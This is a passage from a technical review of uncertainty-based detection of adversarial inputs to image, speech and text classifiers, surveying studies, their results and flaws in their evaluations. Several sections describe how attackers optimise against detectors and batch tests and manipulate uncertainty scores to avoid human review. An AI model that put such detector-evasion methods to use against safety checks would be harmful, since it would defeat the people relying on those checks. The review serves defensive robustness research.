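Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, combined two scores. One is the predictive variance from Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 passes per image. The other measures how close the image's features are to those of training images in the predicted class. If φ(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, this density score is

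K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / s²),

summed over the training images xᵢ of the class that the network predicts for x. The constant s sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance.

They expected the density and variance scores to each catch adversarial images that the other misses. An adversarial image far from the wrong class's training data has a low density even if all the dropout networks agree on it. An image close to both classes' data and to the boundary between them has a normal density but a high variance. They conceded that an image near the wrong class's data but far from the boundary is hard to detect.

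The tests of these scores used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. The attacks were FGSM, two methods that change only a few pixels, and the basic iterative method, which is roughly PGD without the random start. One version of the iterative method stopped as soon as the network gave a wrong answer, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps, well beyond that point. None of the attacks took the detector into account.

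| Attack | Variance rises, MNIST | Variance rises, CIFAR-10 | Density falls, CIFAR-10 | AUROC of both scores, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 92% | 75% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Iterative, stops at the boundary | 99% | 83% | 76% | 0.81 |
| Iterative, continues past it | 61% | 4% | 99% | 0.95 |
| Saliency map, few pixels | 99% | 94% | 92% | 0.92 |
| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels | 99% | 93% | 92% | 0.92 |

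On CIFAR-10, continuing the attack past the decision boundary reversed the effect on variance, which did not rise for 96% of the images. Similarly, the sampled models of the two-weight linear classifier disagreed at the boundary but agreed on the wrong class slightly beyond it. An attacker can get this result by running the attack for longer, without knowing about the detector. The combined detector still caught the CIFAR-10 images, so it must have relied on the density or treated unusually low variance as a warning sign.

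Feinman and colleagues combined the scores with a logistic regression, which they trained on adversarial images from the same attacks they later tested it on. They describe the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm, but this is true only of the two scores, because the weights that combine them were learned from those attacks. The non-adversarial test images included some with random noise of the same size as the attack, so the detector could not succeed just by detecting that an image had been changed. Across all attacks, the AUROC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the house numbers.

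*APRICOT* (2019) adapted both scores to physical patches that make an object detector report objects that aren't there. Dropout variance alone did almost as well as dropout variance combined with density. Many patches had produced a different class from the one their designers intended, which suggested that these detections lay near decision boundaries, where variance works best.

### Ambiguous images and confident errors

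Predictive entropy can also be high for an image that nobody has tampered with. Smith and Gal showed this by taking pairs of MNIST digits from different classes and constructing the image halfway between them in two ways. Averaging the pixels superimposes the digits, which looks like nothing in the training data. Averaging their autoencoder codes gives a plausible but ambiguous digit, such as one between a 1 and a 7. Entropy was high for both kinds of image, but mutual information peaked only for the superimposed ones. The dropout networks all tend to give an ambiguous digit similar, roughly even odds, so their predictions differ little and mutual information stays low. A detector based on entropy would therefore flag many ambiguous but genuine images.

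Smith and Gal then moved to photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, retrained its last layers with dropout and made 20 passes per image. The attacks had full access to the classifier but did not target the score. With a max-norm budget of 5 on the scale of 0 to 255, they obtained these results:

| Attack | Labels changed | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of mutual information |
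| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step (FGSM) | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Iterative with momentum | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUROC of 0.07 means the attacked photographs nearly always had lower entropy than the clean and noisy ones. Smith and Gal suggest that many ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network. The attacks also lower entropy because they keep moving probability to the wrong class after the label has changed.

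The same push lowers the maximum possible mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy. Mutual information still worked here because it was usually lower for the unattacked photographs. Under the basic iterative method, the attacked image had the lower entropy in 93% of comparisons and the higher mutual information in 73%, so both must hold in at least 66%. In those comparisons, the networks were more certain about the attacked image overall, but more of the remaining uncertainty came from disagreement. Against FGSM, mutual information did no better than chance when Smith and Gal left out the attacks that had failed to change the label.

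A detector could flag unusually low entropy instead. Its AUROC would be 0.95 against the momentum attack but only 0.57 against FGSM. It would also miss an attack that stops at the decision boundary, where entropy is high.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by lowering the variance of clean images. For each image, their method chooses the probabilities of keeping units layer by layer to make the output variance as low as possible, whereas ordinary dropout uses the same probability for every unit. They assume that this removes most of the variance for a clean image but less for an adversarial one, because the network responds less stably to adversarial images. They support this assumption with experiments rather than a proof.

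The gains were modest. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC against a mixture of seven attack settings was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for ordinary dropout. Against the basic iterative method with a budget of 10/255, the AUROC was 0.67, slightly below ordinary dropout's 0.70.

Another test used an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to raise the classification loss and lower the variance at the same time. The AUROC changed only slightly, and the attack changed fewer labels. But this attacker took a single FGSM step, which is a weak attack on the cat and dog photographs used. At a budget of 10, plain FGSM left the classifier's accuracy at 75%, while the momentum attack reduced it to 13%.

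### Speech and text

In speech recognition, entropy reliably flagged adversarial inputs, but disagreement did not. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) attacked a recogniser for spoken digits. Its network gives probabilities for 95 speech states at each moment, and a decoder turns these into a sequence of digits. The attacker had full access to the network and used PGD to make the recogniser output a randomly chosen sequence, but did not try to lower any uncertainty score.

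For entropy, the researchers took the highest value over the whole recording. The detector fits a normal distribution to the scores of 1,000 clean recordings and flags values that are improbable under it. It therefore needs no adversarial examples for training, and it can flag values that are unusually low as well as unusually high. With a budget of 0.05, the AUROCs were as follows:

| Network | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
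| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.989 | – | – |
| Ensemble of five | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.455 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.978 | 0.498 | 0.637 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.988 | 0.794 | 0.667 |

With a smaller budget of 0.02, entropy scored at least 0.991 for every network, but the other two measures changed erratically. For example, variance under dropout rose to 0.937, while mutual information for the Bayesian network fell to 0.462.

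The difference from the photographs probably comes from the task. Spoken digits are rarely ambiguous, and the recognisers got 97% to 99% of the words in clean recordings right, so entropy should give few false alarms. The attack also has to impose a wrong sequence over the whole recording, and one uncertain moment is enough to raise the maximum entropy. The attack often failed to impose that sequence, and the accuracy of the attacker's intended words was only 0.4 to 0.7 for the three recognisers with several sets of weights.

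The single network detected attacks as well as the others did. These results therefore support uncertainty scores in general but give little support to the idea that plausible models disagree about adversarial inputs.

Most attacks on text replace words or characters until the predicted class changes, then stop. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found that stopping there makes detection look easier than it is, because earlier detectors mostly caught attacks that left the top two classes with similar probabilities. Yin and colleagues therefore let each search continue until the wrong class had a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They chose these thresholds so that the model was, on average, about as confident on adversarial texts as on natural ones.

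Their own detector combines predictive variance with sensitivity to the input. They calculate the variance from ten dropout passes. To measure sensitivity, they mask random words, usually in 100 versions of the text, and calculate the average drop in the probability of the model's original prediction. They then convert each score to a p-value, the share of clean training texts with a score at least as high, and multiply the two p-values. If 5% of clean texts have at least as high a variance and 10% have at least as high a sensitivity, the product is 0.005. If the two scores were independent, about 3% of clean texts would have a product this small or smaller.

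On sentences from film reviews, against an attack that replaces words, the detectors found the following shares of adversarial texts when they could wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones:

| Detector | Attack stops at the boundary | Attack continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | 64% | 31% |
| Feature density | 63% | 32% |
| Variance and masking combined | 67% | 62% |

Across four datasets and four attacks, the combined detector's AUROC on the attacks that continued ranged from 0.76 to 0.98. Neither component was always better. Under the same word-replacement attack, masking alone caught 99% and variance alone 82% on news articles, while on the sentence-pair task they caught 60% and 65%.

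Some of the texts the detector missed had changed in meaning, so their original labels no longer applied. For one attack on film reviews, people judged that the sentiment had changed in 60% of the missed texts, compared with 14% of the detected ones. In one missed review, the attack had replaced "bright" with "bad". The model's new answer was correct, so high uncertainty would not be expected.

The attacks that continued were designed to defeat confidence-based detectors rather than the two scores that Yin and colleagues use. A probability of 0.9 is also not very extreme. Predictive variance tends to follow p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.999. If an attack on text could push the probability as high as 0.999, the dropout variance might well fall below that of clean texts, as it did for Feinman and colleagues.

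All these detectors judge inputs one at a time, which is a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 film reviews are adversarial. A detector that catches 67% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean texts will raise about 106 alarms, of which only about seven are correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

### Testing a whole batch

A defender can also test whether a batch of inputs looks clean as a whole. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the batch with a reference set of clean images, using two statistics based on the features f(x) in the classifier's second-to-last layer.

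The first statistic concerns how widely the features are spread across the batch. For m images, the spread is

V = 1 − average of exp(−‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖² / b²) over all pairs of different images,

where b is a distance scale. V is close to 0 if all the images have nearly the same features and close to 1 if the features are far apart. The statistic is the squared difference between the batch's V and that of the reference set. This is a variance across inputs, whereas predictive variance compares models at one input.

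The second statistic measures how each image's features respond to small noise. The method adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to the image 200 times and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features. It then tests whether these matrices have the same distribution in the batch as in the reference set. Zhou and colleagues expect larger responses from adversarial images because many lie near a decision boundary. In a toy classifier with two inputs, moving the points towards the boundary raised only this statistic, and spreading them out raised only the first.

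Both statistics detect changes in either direction, so they can also flag an attack that makes the features unusually tightly clustered or unusually stable. This is an advantage over a detector that flags only high uncertainty.

The method combines the two statistics, accounting for how they vary together in clean data, and sets the threshold with a permutation test. It pools the batch with the reference images, splits the pool at random 100 times and recomputes the combined statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the real split gives a larger value than about 95% of the random ones. If the batch is clean, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

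Zhou and colleagues tested batches of 50 adversarial images. The table gives the detection power, the share of these batches that the combined test flagged. AutoAttack is a standard collection of four attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack | 0.298 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
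| Basic iterative method | 0.219 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.196 | 0.634 | 0.989 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.528 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| FGSM | 0.810 | 0.842 | 0.987 | 0.135 | 0.312 | 0.966 |
| PGD | 0.663 | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.813 | 0.994 |

At the common budget of 8/255, the power was 1.000 in every case. For PGD on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the test reached a power of 1.000 with ten images, while an earlier batch test that compares average features reached only 0.292. But the iterative attacks ran for only five steps, so they may have ended closer to the boundary than longer attacks would.

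A batch is easier to judge than one input because averaging removes much of the variation between images. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 and is on average 0.5 higher for adversarial images. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector for single images catches 13% of attacks, and its AUROC is 0.64. The average score of 50 images has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a detector that uses this average catches 97% of fully adversarial batches at the same false-alarm rate. But it doesn't identify the adversarial images in a mixed batch. Zhou and colleagues describe how to rank the images by their contribution to the statistics, but their guarantee covers only the batch as a whole.

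The advantage shrinks quickly when adversarial images are rare. If only 10% of the batch is adversarial, the average in the example shifts by 0.05, and the detector catches about 10% of such batches. Restoring the original power would take a batch 100 times as large. In general, halving the adversarial share requires about four times as many images to keep the same power.

The reference set has to grow too. With n reference images and m images in the batch, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m), which can't exceed n. Zhou and colleagues kept n at 100 and used PGD with a budget of 8/255. When 10% of the images were adversarial, the test's power rose from 0.650 for a batch of 50 to 0.961 for a batch of 1,000. At 5% it rose only from 0.150 to 0.396, and at 1% it stayed close to the false-alarm rate.

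A harmless change in the data can also trigger an alarm, because the test checks whether two sets of images differ, whatever the cause. On a newer collection of photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, the two statistics raised alarms for 9.8% and 7.8% of clean batches instead of the nominal 5%. When the thresholds were raised so that only 1% of these batches caused alarms, the statistics still detected more than 99% of the PGD batches.

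Zhou and colleagues also tested multi-step attacks on the detector itself, which Feinman and colleagues, Smith and Gal, and the studies of speech and text did not. They changed PGD to raise the classification loss while lowering the test statistic, with a budget of 4/255. For batches of ten, the power of the spread statistic fell from 1.000 to 0.186, and the power of the noise statistic fell from 0.486 to 0.388. The combined test still had a power of 0.818 for batches of ten and 1.000 for batches of 50.

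This attack also ran for only five steps. A 200-step Carlini–Wagner attack, which tried to fool the classifier and evade the detector with as small a change as possible, did better. The combined test flagged 44.8% of its batches of 50 images, and a recent single-image detector caught none of its images.

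## Do they still work when the attacker knows about them?

Uncertainty scores for single inputs mostly stop working once an attacker optimises against them. Some fail even when the attack targets only the predicted class, if it runs for long enough. The oldest evidence is on dropout variance, which Feinman and colleagues combined with feature density.

### Dropout variance

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Feinman and colleagues' scores. They considered attackers who ignore the detector, attackers who know everything about it, and attackers who know its design but not its parameters. Their attack looks for the smallest change δ that makes a network predict a chosen wrong class, by minimising

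‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ).

The loss ℓ falls as the chosen class's score (the network's output for that class before the softmax) catches up with the highest score among the other classes. The constant c balances this loss against the size of the change.

The dropout detector makes 30 passes, adds up the variances of the class probabilities and rejects the image if the sum exceeds 0.02. On MNIST it caught 96% of the examples from FGSM and a few-pixel attack, while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean images. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, it caught 75% of the examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. None of these attacks were designed to evade the detector. Attacks that seek the smallest change also tend to end close to the decision boundary, where predictions vary between dropout passes, so these tests probably favoured the detector.

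Their first attempt to evade the detector failed. They merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which the function outputs whenever the variance is above the threshold, and attacked that function. The detector still caught 60% of the examples. The variance depends on probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, while the scores range over about one, so no value of c suited both and gradient descent made little progress. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the detector was fairly robust.

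In the attack that worked, Carlini and Wagner drew several dropout networks, held each one fixed and minimised the sum of their losses, so that the same change had to fool all of them. This objective has no variance term, but the variance is still close to zero if every network confidently predicts the same wrong class. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. In terms of the earlier identity, the attacker looked for changes that shift the mean of the models' outputs but produce little disagreement between them.

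Dropout variance was nonetheless the hardest of the ten detectors to defeat, probably because an attacker must fool almost every dropout network. If each network is nearly certain of either the true class or the attacker's class, and a share q of them chooses the true one, the variances sum to about 2q(1 − q). When only one network out of 30 chooses the true class, the sum is 0.064, three times the threshold. To have a 98% chance of fooling all 30, an example must fool each random network with a probability of about 99.93%. Without the detector, fooling just over half of them would be enough to change the averaged prediction.

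To do this, the attacker has to change the image more. On MNIST, the average Euclidean length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 5/255 per value, and people can't see it.

Most of the other detectors cost the attacker much less. Two that relied on training a network to recognise adversarial examples raised the length on MNIST only to about 2.3. Feature density did slightly better than dropout there, at 3.81, but on CIFAR-10 it failed without any effort by the attacker: 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. (Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density in 92% of cases, using a few-pixel version of the attack.)

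Carlini and Wagner explain the extra distortion by comparing dropout to keeping the network secret. Since attackers can't know which units will be off, their example has to work on networks they have never seen. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples that transfer between separately trained networks require about four times the distortion of ordinary ones, which is close to the increase that dropout caused. Once dropout is in use, keeping the network secret adds little further protection. On MNIST, examples built on one dropout network fooled another trained on different images 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion. They considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

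### Confident errors on a Gaussian process

Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered the variance indirectly. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) constrained uncertainty explicitly in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. They searched for the smallest change to an input that gives a wrong class a confidence above 0.95 without increasing the uncertainty.

They attacked a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model closely related to an infinitely wide neural network. Its uncertainty changes smoothly with the input, whereas a Bayesian neural network's is rough and hard to optimise. Each of the five tasks had two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, or the digits 3 and 8.

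The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence often ended at about 0.948. Requiring low uncertainty as well barely increased how much the inputs had to change. On the two tasks with digits, the average change per pixel was 0.053 and 0.030, compared with 0.053 and 0.029 for an attack designed only to produce high confidence. Telling trousers from ankle boots was harder to disrupt and took a change of 0.194.

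Grosse and colleagues then tested the examples on a Bayesian neural network that had not been used to construct them. It misclassified many of them with high confidence and low variance, but it misclassified examples constructed on an ordinary network less often, and usually with high variance. This may explain some of the more favourable earlier results, such as the finding in *How Wrong Am I?* (2017) that Gaussian process uncertainty usually reflected standard attacks. Examples built on a Bayesian model exploit features that also produce confident predictions in another Bayesian model, rather than the quirks of one ordinary network.

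In this experiment, the Gaussian process learned from only 750 examples per task, and the results for the Bayesian network are histograms rather than detection rates. For Gaussian processes, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019) computes provable limits on the class probabilities over a whole set of inputs instead of searching for attacks.

### Four ways to approximate the posterior

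Feng and colleagues ran the most thorough test, comparing Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, ordinary variational inference and function-space variational inference, which fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took too much computation for CIFAR-10, and they used it only on a four-layer network with about 100,000 weights.

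The attacks were FGSM, 40 steps of PGD, and a two-stage attack called PGD+. The first 40 steps of PGD+ try to make the model misclassify the image. The next 40 start from the resulting image and lower the model's predictive entropy, while staying within the perturbation budget around the original. Carlini and Wagner had used the same order against feature-density detection. PGD+ worked better than using all 80 steps to cause misclassification, and better than optimizing a weighted sum of the two goals. Each final prediction was an average over 100 posterior draws.

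PGD left the Bayesian networks with almost no accuracy. On MNIST, the four-layer versions kept between 0.5% and 0.6%, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network. On FashionMNIST they kept between 5% and 7%, compared with 8%. On CIFAR-10, the larger Bayesian networks kept between 4% and 5%, about the same as an ordinary one. The Bayesian networks showed no clear advantage at smaller budgets either.

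For detection, Feng and colleagues rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy. They also tried mutual information and found no advantage. The table gives the average selective accuracy on an even mix of clean and adversarial images, which is 50% for random rejection:

| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
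| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, variational | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, function-space variational | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| FashionMNIST, function-space variational | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
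| CIFAR-10, variational | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space variational | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The limits of 12.5% and 87.5% that Feng and colleagues give for this measure are slightly off because they assume that accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate. If rejecting inputs by a perfect score removes a share r of them, all adversarial, the accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r). The average is then about 85%, and the corresponding minimum is about 15%, so the 20% results on CIFAR-10 are very close to the worst possible. FGSM can exceed the upper limit because it leaves many images correctly classified.

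In all but one of the PGD results, accuracy is below 50%, so the system tends to reject clean images before adversarial ones. PGD ignores the uncertainty score, like the attacks in the previous section. Its forty steps move an image well past the decision boundary, where its entropy drops below that of clean images. FGSM usually doesn't move images that far, so the same scores appear to work against it.

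### The exception on MNIST

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST stayed above chance, at 60% under PGD+. Suppose that a score ranks some of the adversarial images above every clean image and can't distinguish the rest from clean ones. An average of 60% then means that it singles out about 36% of the adversarial images. Accuracy would rise from 50% to 61% once the system had rejected 18% of its inputs, and further rejections wouldn't help. Such a score detects some attacks, but about four in ten accepted answers would still be wrong.

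Accurate inference may be the reason. As in the two-weight model, variance warns of an attack in directions that the training data left undetermined, if the method keeps some spread there. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does this better than the approximations, and MNIST has many such directions because its border pixels are almost always black. A budget of 0.3 lets the attack brighten them considerably. Carlini and Wagner found that another detector worked on MNIST because of these pixels and failed on CIFAR-10. This explanation would also fit the result on FashionMNIST, where the budget is a third as large and the score falls to 41%, though Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is still the best method there. Repeating PGD+ with the border pixels held fixed would be an easy check.

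Another possibility is that the network had seen less data. Feng and colleagues' appendix describes training with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 10,000 MNIST images, a sixth of the usual training set, which would widen the posterior. But that network was about 96% accurate, while the one in the main results reached 99.3%, so they may not be the same network.

The attack may also have been too weak. Its entropy stage reduced the score by only three points here, compared with 21 for function-space variational inference. Carlini and Wagner's dropout attack went from failure to near-complete success when they changed the objective. An attack that forces a fixed set of posterior samples to agree on one wrong class might be similarly effective here, so 60% is best read as an upper limit.

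### Errors that made models look robust

Feng and colleagues also examined the code behind earlier claims. Carbone and colleagues had reported that Bayesian networks on MNIST kept almost all of their accuracy under gradient attacks. After corrections to the attack, the results were very different:

| Network and attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
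| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Part of the drop may come from a larger attack budget, since Carbone and colleagues' figures are for a budget of 0.1, while Feng and colleagues' appendix gives 0.3 for the new attack. But even at 0.1, random changes did more damage than the gradient attacks, which was already a sign of a problem.

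One error was applying the softmax twice. Standard attack software takes a network's raw scores and applies the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so its outputs are already probabilities. If one of ten classes has all the probability, a second softmax lowers that class from 1 to 0.23 and raises each of the other nine from 0 to 0.085. The loss that the attacker tries to raise then stays between 1.46 and 2.46, however wrong the model becomes.

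The networks also had very large scores. If the leading score is 20 above the other nine, the softmax gives a probability within two hundred-millionths of 1, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient is exactly zero. FGSM and PGD use the gradient's sign, so they can follow a tiny gradient but not a zero one. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while constructing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unchanged network. They also used the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction instead of averaging the individual gradients. Their criticism applies to the experiments, not to the theorem about cancelling gradients.

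They found the double softmax and two other mistakes in Smith and Gal's code for photographs of cats and dogs. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs, was still in training mode, in which it uses the statistics of the current batch. Clean, noisy and adversarial images went through the network in separate batches, so its output for an image could depend on which kind of batch the image was in. The code also clipped the noisy images to between 0 and 1, although their pixels ranged from 0 to 255. This erased nearly all their content and gave them very low mutual information. Because they counted as harmless inputs, the detector looked better than it was.

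With these errors fixed, rejecting uncertain images worked no better than rejecting at random, and mutual information was no better than entropy. The previous section's AUROC of 0.73 for mutual information is therefore not good evidence that disagreement reveals attacks. Feng and colleagues then attacked the network with dropout off, and started from the result to lower the uncertainty with dropout on. This reduced accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector.

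In 2021, Zhang, Hua and colleagues published a defence that adds a penalty to the training of a Bayesian network. The problem with this defence was its evaluation, which computed each gradient from one random draw of the weights and used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, though the largest permitted change was 0.3. Each step therefore pushed every pixel to one end of its allowed range. With corrected settings, accuracy fell from 3.6% to 0.04% at that limit, and from 11.4% to 4.2% at a limit of 0.16.

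All of these mistakes made the attack weaker or the detector look better. A bug that makes an attack fail looks like a successful defence, so researchers have little reason to search for it. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that gradients don't vanish during the attack and raising the budget until the model fails. If it doesn't fail at a very large budget, the attack is probably faulty.

### From a detector to a classifier

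Another way to judge a claim that a detector is robust is to work out what else it would imply. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes half as large.

The detector in this theorem either names a class or rejects the input. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it names the right class for the clean image and, for every change of up to ε, either names the right class or rejects. The new classifier has no option to reject. Given an input x̂, it works as follows:

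- If the detector accepts x̂, return the detector's class.
- If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the class of that input.

Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x. The detector rejects every misclassified input within ε of x, so the answer is right. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

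Nobody could run the theorem's classifier in practice, because it has to search too many images for one that is accepted. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a change of up to 4/255 allows nine settings for each, or about 10^2931 images in total. Gradient methods can look for an accepted image but can't guarantee finding one.

The reverse also holds. A classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects any input within ε/2 of one it classifies differently. This detector rejects or misclassifies clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

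By the theorem, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known result at the time was about 79%. Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. One detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of Euclidean length 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. The gap was smaller for Feinman and colleagues' detector, at 43% compared with 36%. Most of the 14 evaluations had used only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

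Tramèr argues that even an impractical classifier would be surprising, because it would need no more training data than the detector, and data seem to limit robustness more than computation does. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but falls short on new ones. He acknowledges that nobody has proved that unlimited computation at test time wouldn't help. The predicted relation holds closely for certified defences, whose robustness is proven. One classifier certified 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and a separate detector certified 37% at 8/255.

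The theorem applies however the detector works, so it covers every uncertainty score, including one from an exact posterior. It therefore covers Gal and Smith's idealised network. If such a network were confident on ordinary photographs and unconfident on every perturbed one that it would get wrong, it could be used to build a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large. Better uncertainty estimates may still help solve robust classification, but using them to detect every such error would require solving it.

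The reduction applies only to worst-case claims, so catching 95% of one attack's examples doesn't imply that a robust classifier exists. An AUROC can't be converted into a claim about classifier robustness either, because it doesn't fix a threshold. The theorem also allows a detector to withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can, which would be a worthwhile gain.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) began a study of the difference between detecting adversarial inputs and answering them correctly. The revised version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), proves that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation at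 that point, so his doubt that inefficiency could make a classifier more robust can't hold in general. But the proof concerns specially constructed generative tasks and relies on several cryptographic assumptions. It gives no reason to expect the same for photographs, or to trust a detector tested only against weak attacks.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations differ widely in strength. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares ordinary, Bayesian and ensemble networks on MNIST under FGSM with perturbations of up to 0.05. Its PGD attack takes ten steps of 1/255, so it can move a pixel at most 0.039 from its starting point, about an eighth of the usual perturbation budget. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses more demanding attacks, including PGD+ and one that raises the entropy, to test Bayesian networks trained on simulated attackers.

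*AdROD* (2026) tests an object detector for self-driving cars against an attack on its use of uncertainty. A second network generates many sets of weights for the detector, and one version uses uncertainty to select among them. The attacker designs a patch that hides an object, optimising it over several sets of weights and adding a term that targets the selection rule. The researchers varied the strength of this term from 0 to 100 and report that the detector stayed robust.

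Patches optimised over two sets of weights gave the strongest attack, and those optimised over more sets worked less well. This suggests caution, because an attacker who has more sets can always ignore the extra ones, so the best possible attack can't get worse. The optimisation probably failed to find the strongest attack, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on dropout. Tramèr's theorem can't provide a check here, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

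Testing whole batches has held up better than testing single images. Zhou and colleagues aimed PGD attacks at their two statistics. The attacks evaded detection in most batches of ten adversarial images, but with batches of fifty, the feature-spread statistic flagged 61% and the statistic based on small noise flagged 91%. An attacker can make each image look nearly normal, but the small differences that remain add up over a batch.

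## Can an attacker change the uncertainty itself, and can training prevent it?

The attackers discussed so far wanted a wrong answer, and the uncertainty score was only an obstacle to them. An attacker can also change the score without changing the answer, because the model computes the score from the input.

For two classes, let z = log(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of the predicted class. The input gradient of the predictive entropy is then

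∇ₓH = −z · p(1 − p) · ∇ₓz.

The score's sensitivity is therefore the sensitivity of the log-odds times a factor that depends on confidence. This factor is zero at the decision boundary, where entropy peaks, rises to a maximum of 0.22 at p = 0.82, and falls to 0.045 at p = 0.99.

In the earlier example, the image's top class leads by 2 points and the gradient has length 4, so the boundary is 0.5 away. The entropy is 0.37. Moving the image 0.25 towards the boundary raises the entropy to 0.58, and moving it 0.25 in the opposite direction lowers it to 0.19. The predicted class is the same in all three cases.

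An attacker may want to raise or lower a model's uncertainty score, depending on the goal. Suppose a hospital's software accepts 950 of 1,000 scans and sends the 50 most uncertain ones to a doctor. Raising the uncertainty of 100 accepted scans would triple the doctor's work, while lowering the uncertainty of a scan meant for the doctor would get it accepted without review. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) call these underconfidence and overconfidence attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, and they tested only overconfidence attacks.

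### Errors that look surer than correct answers

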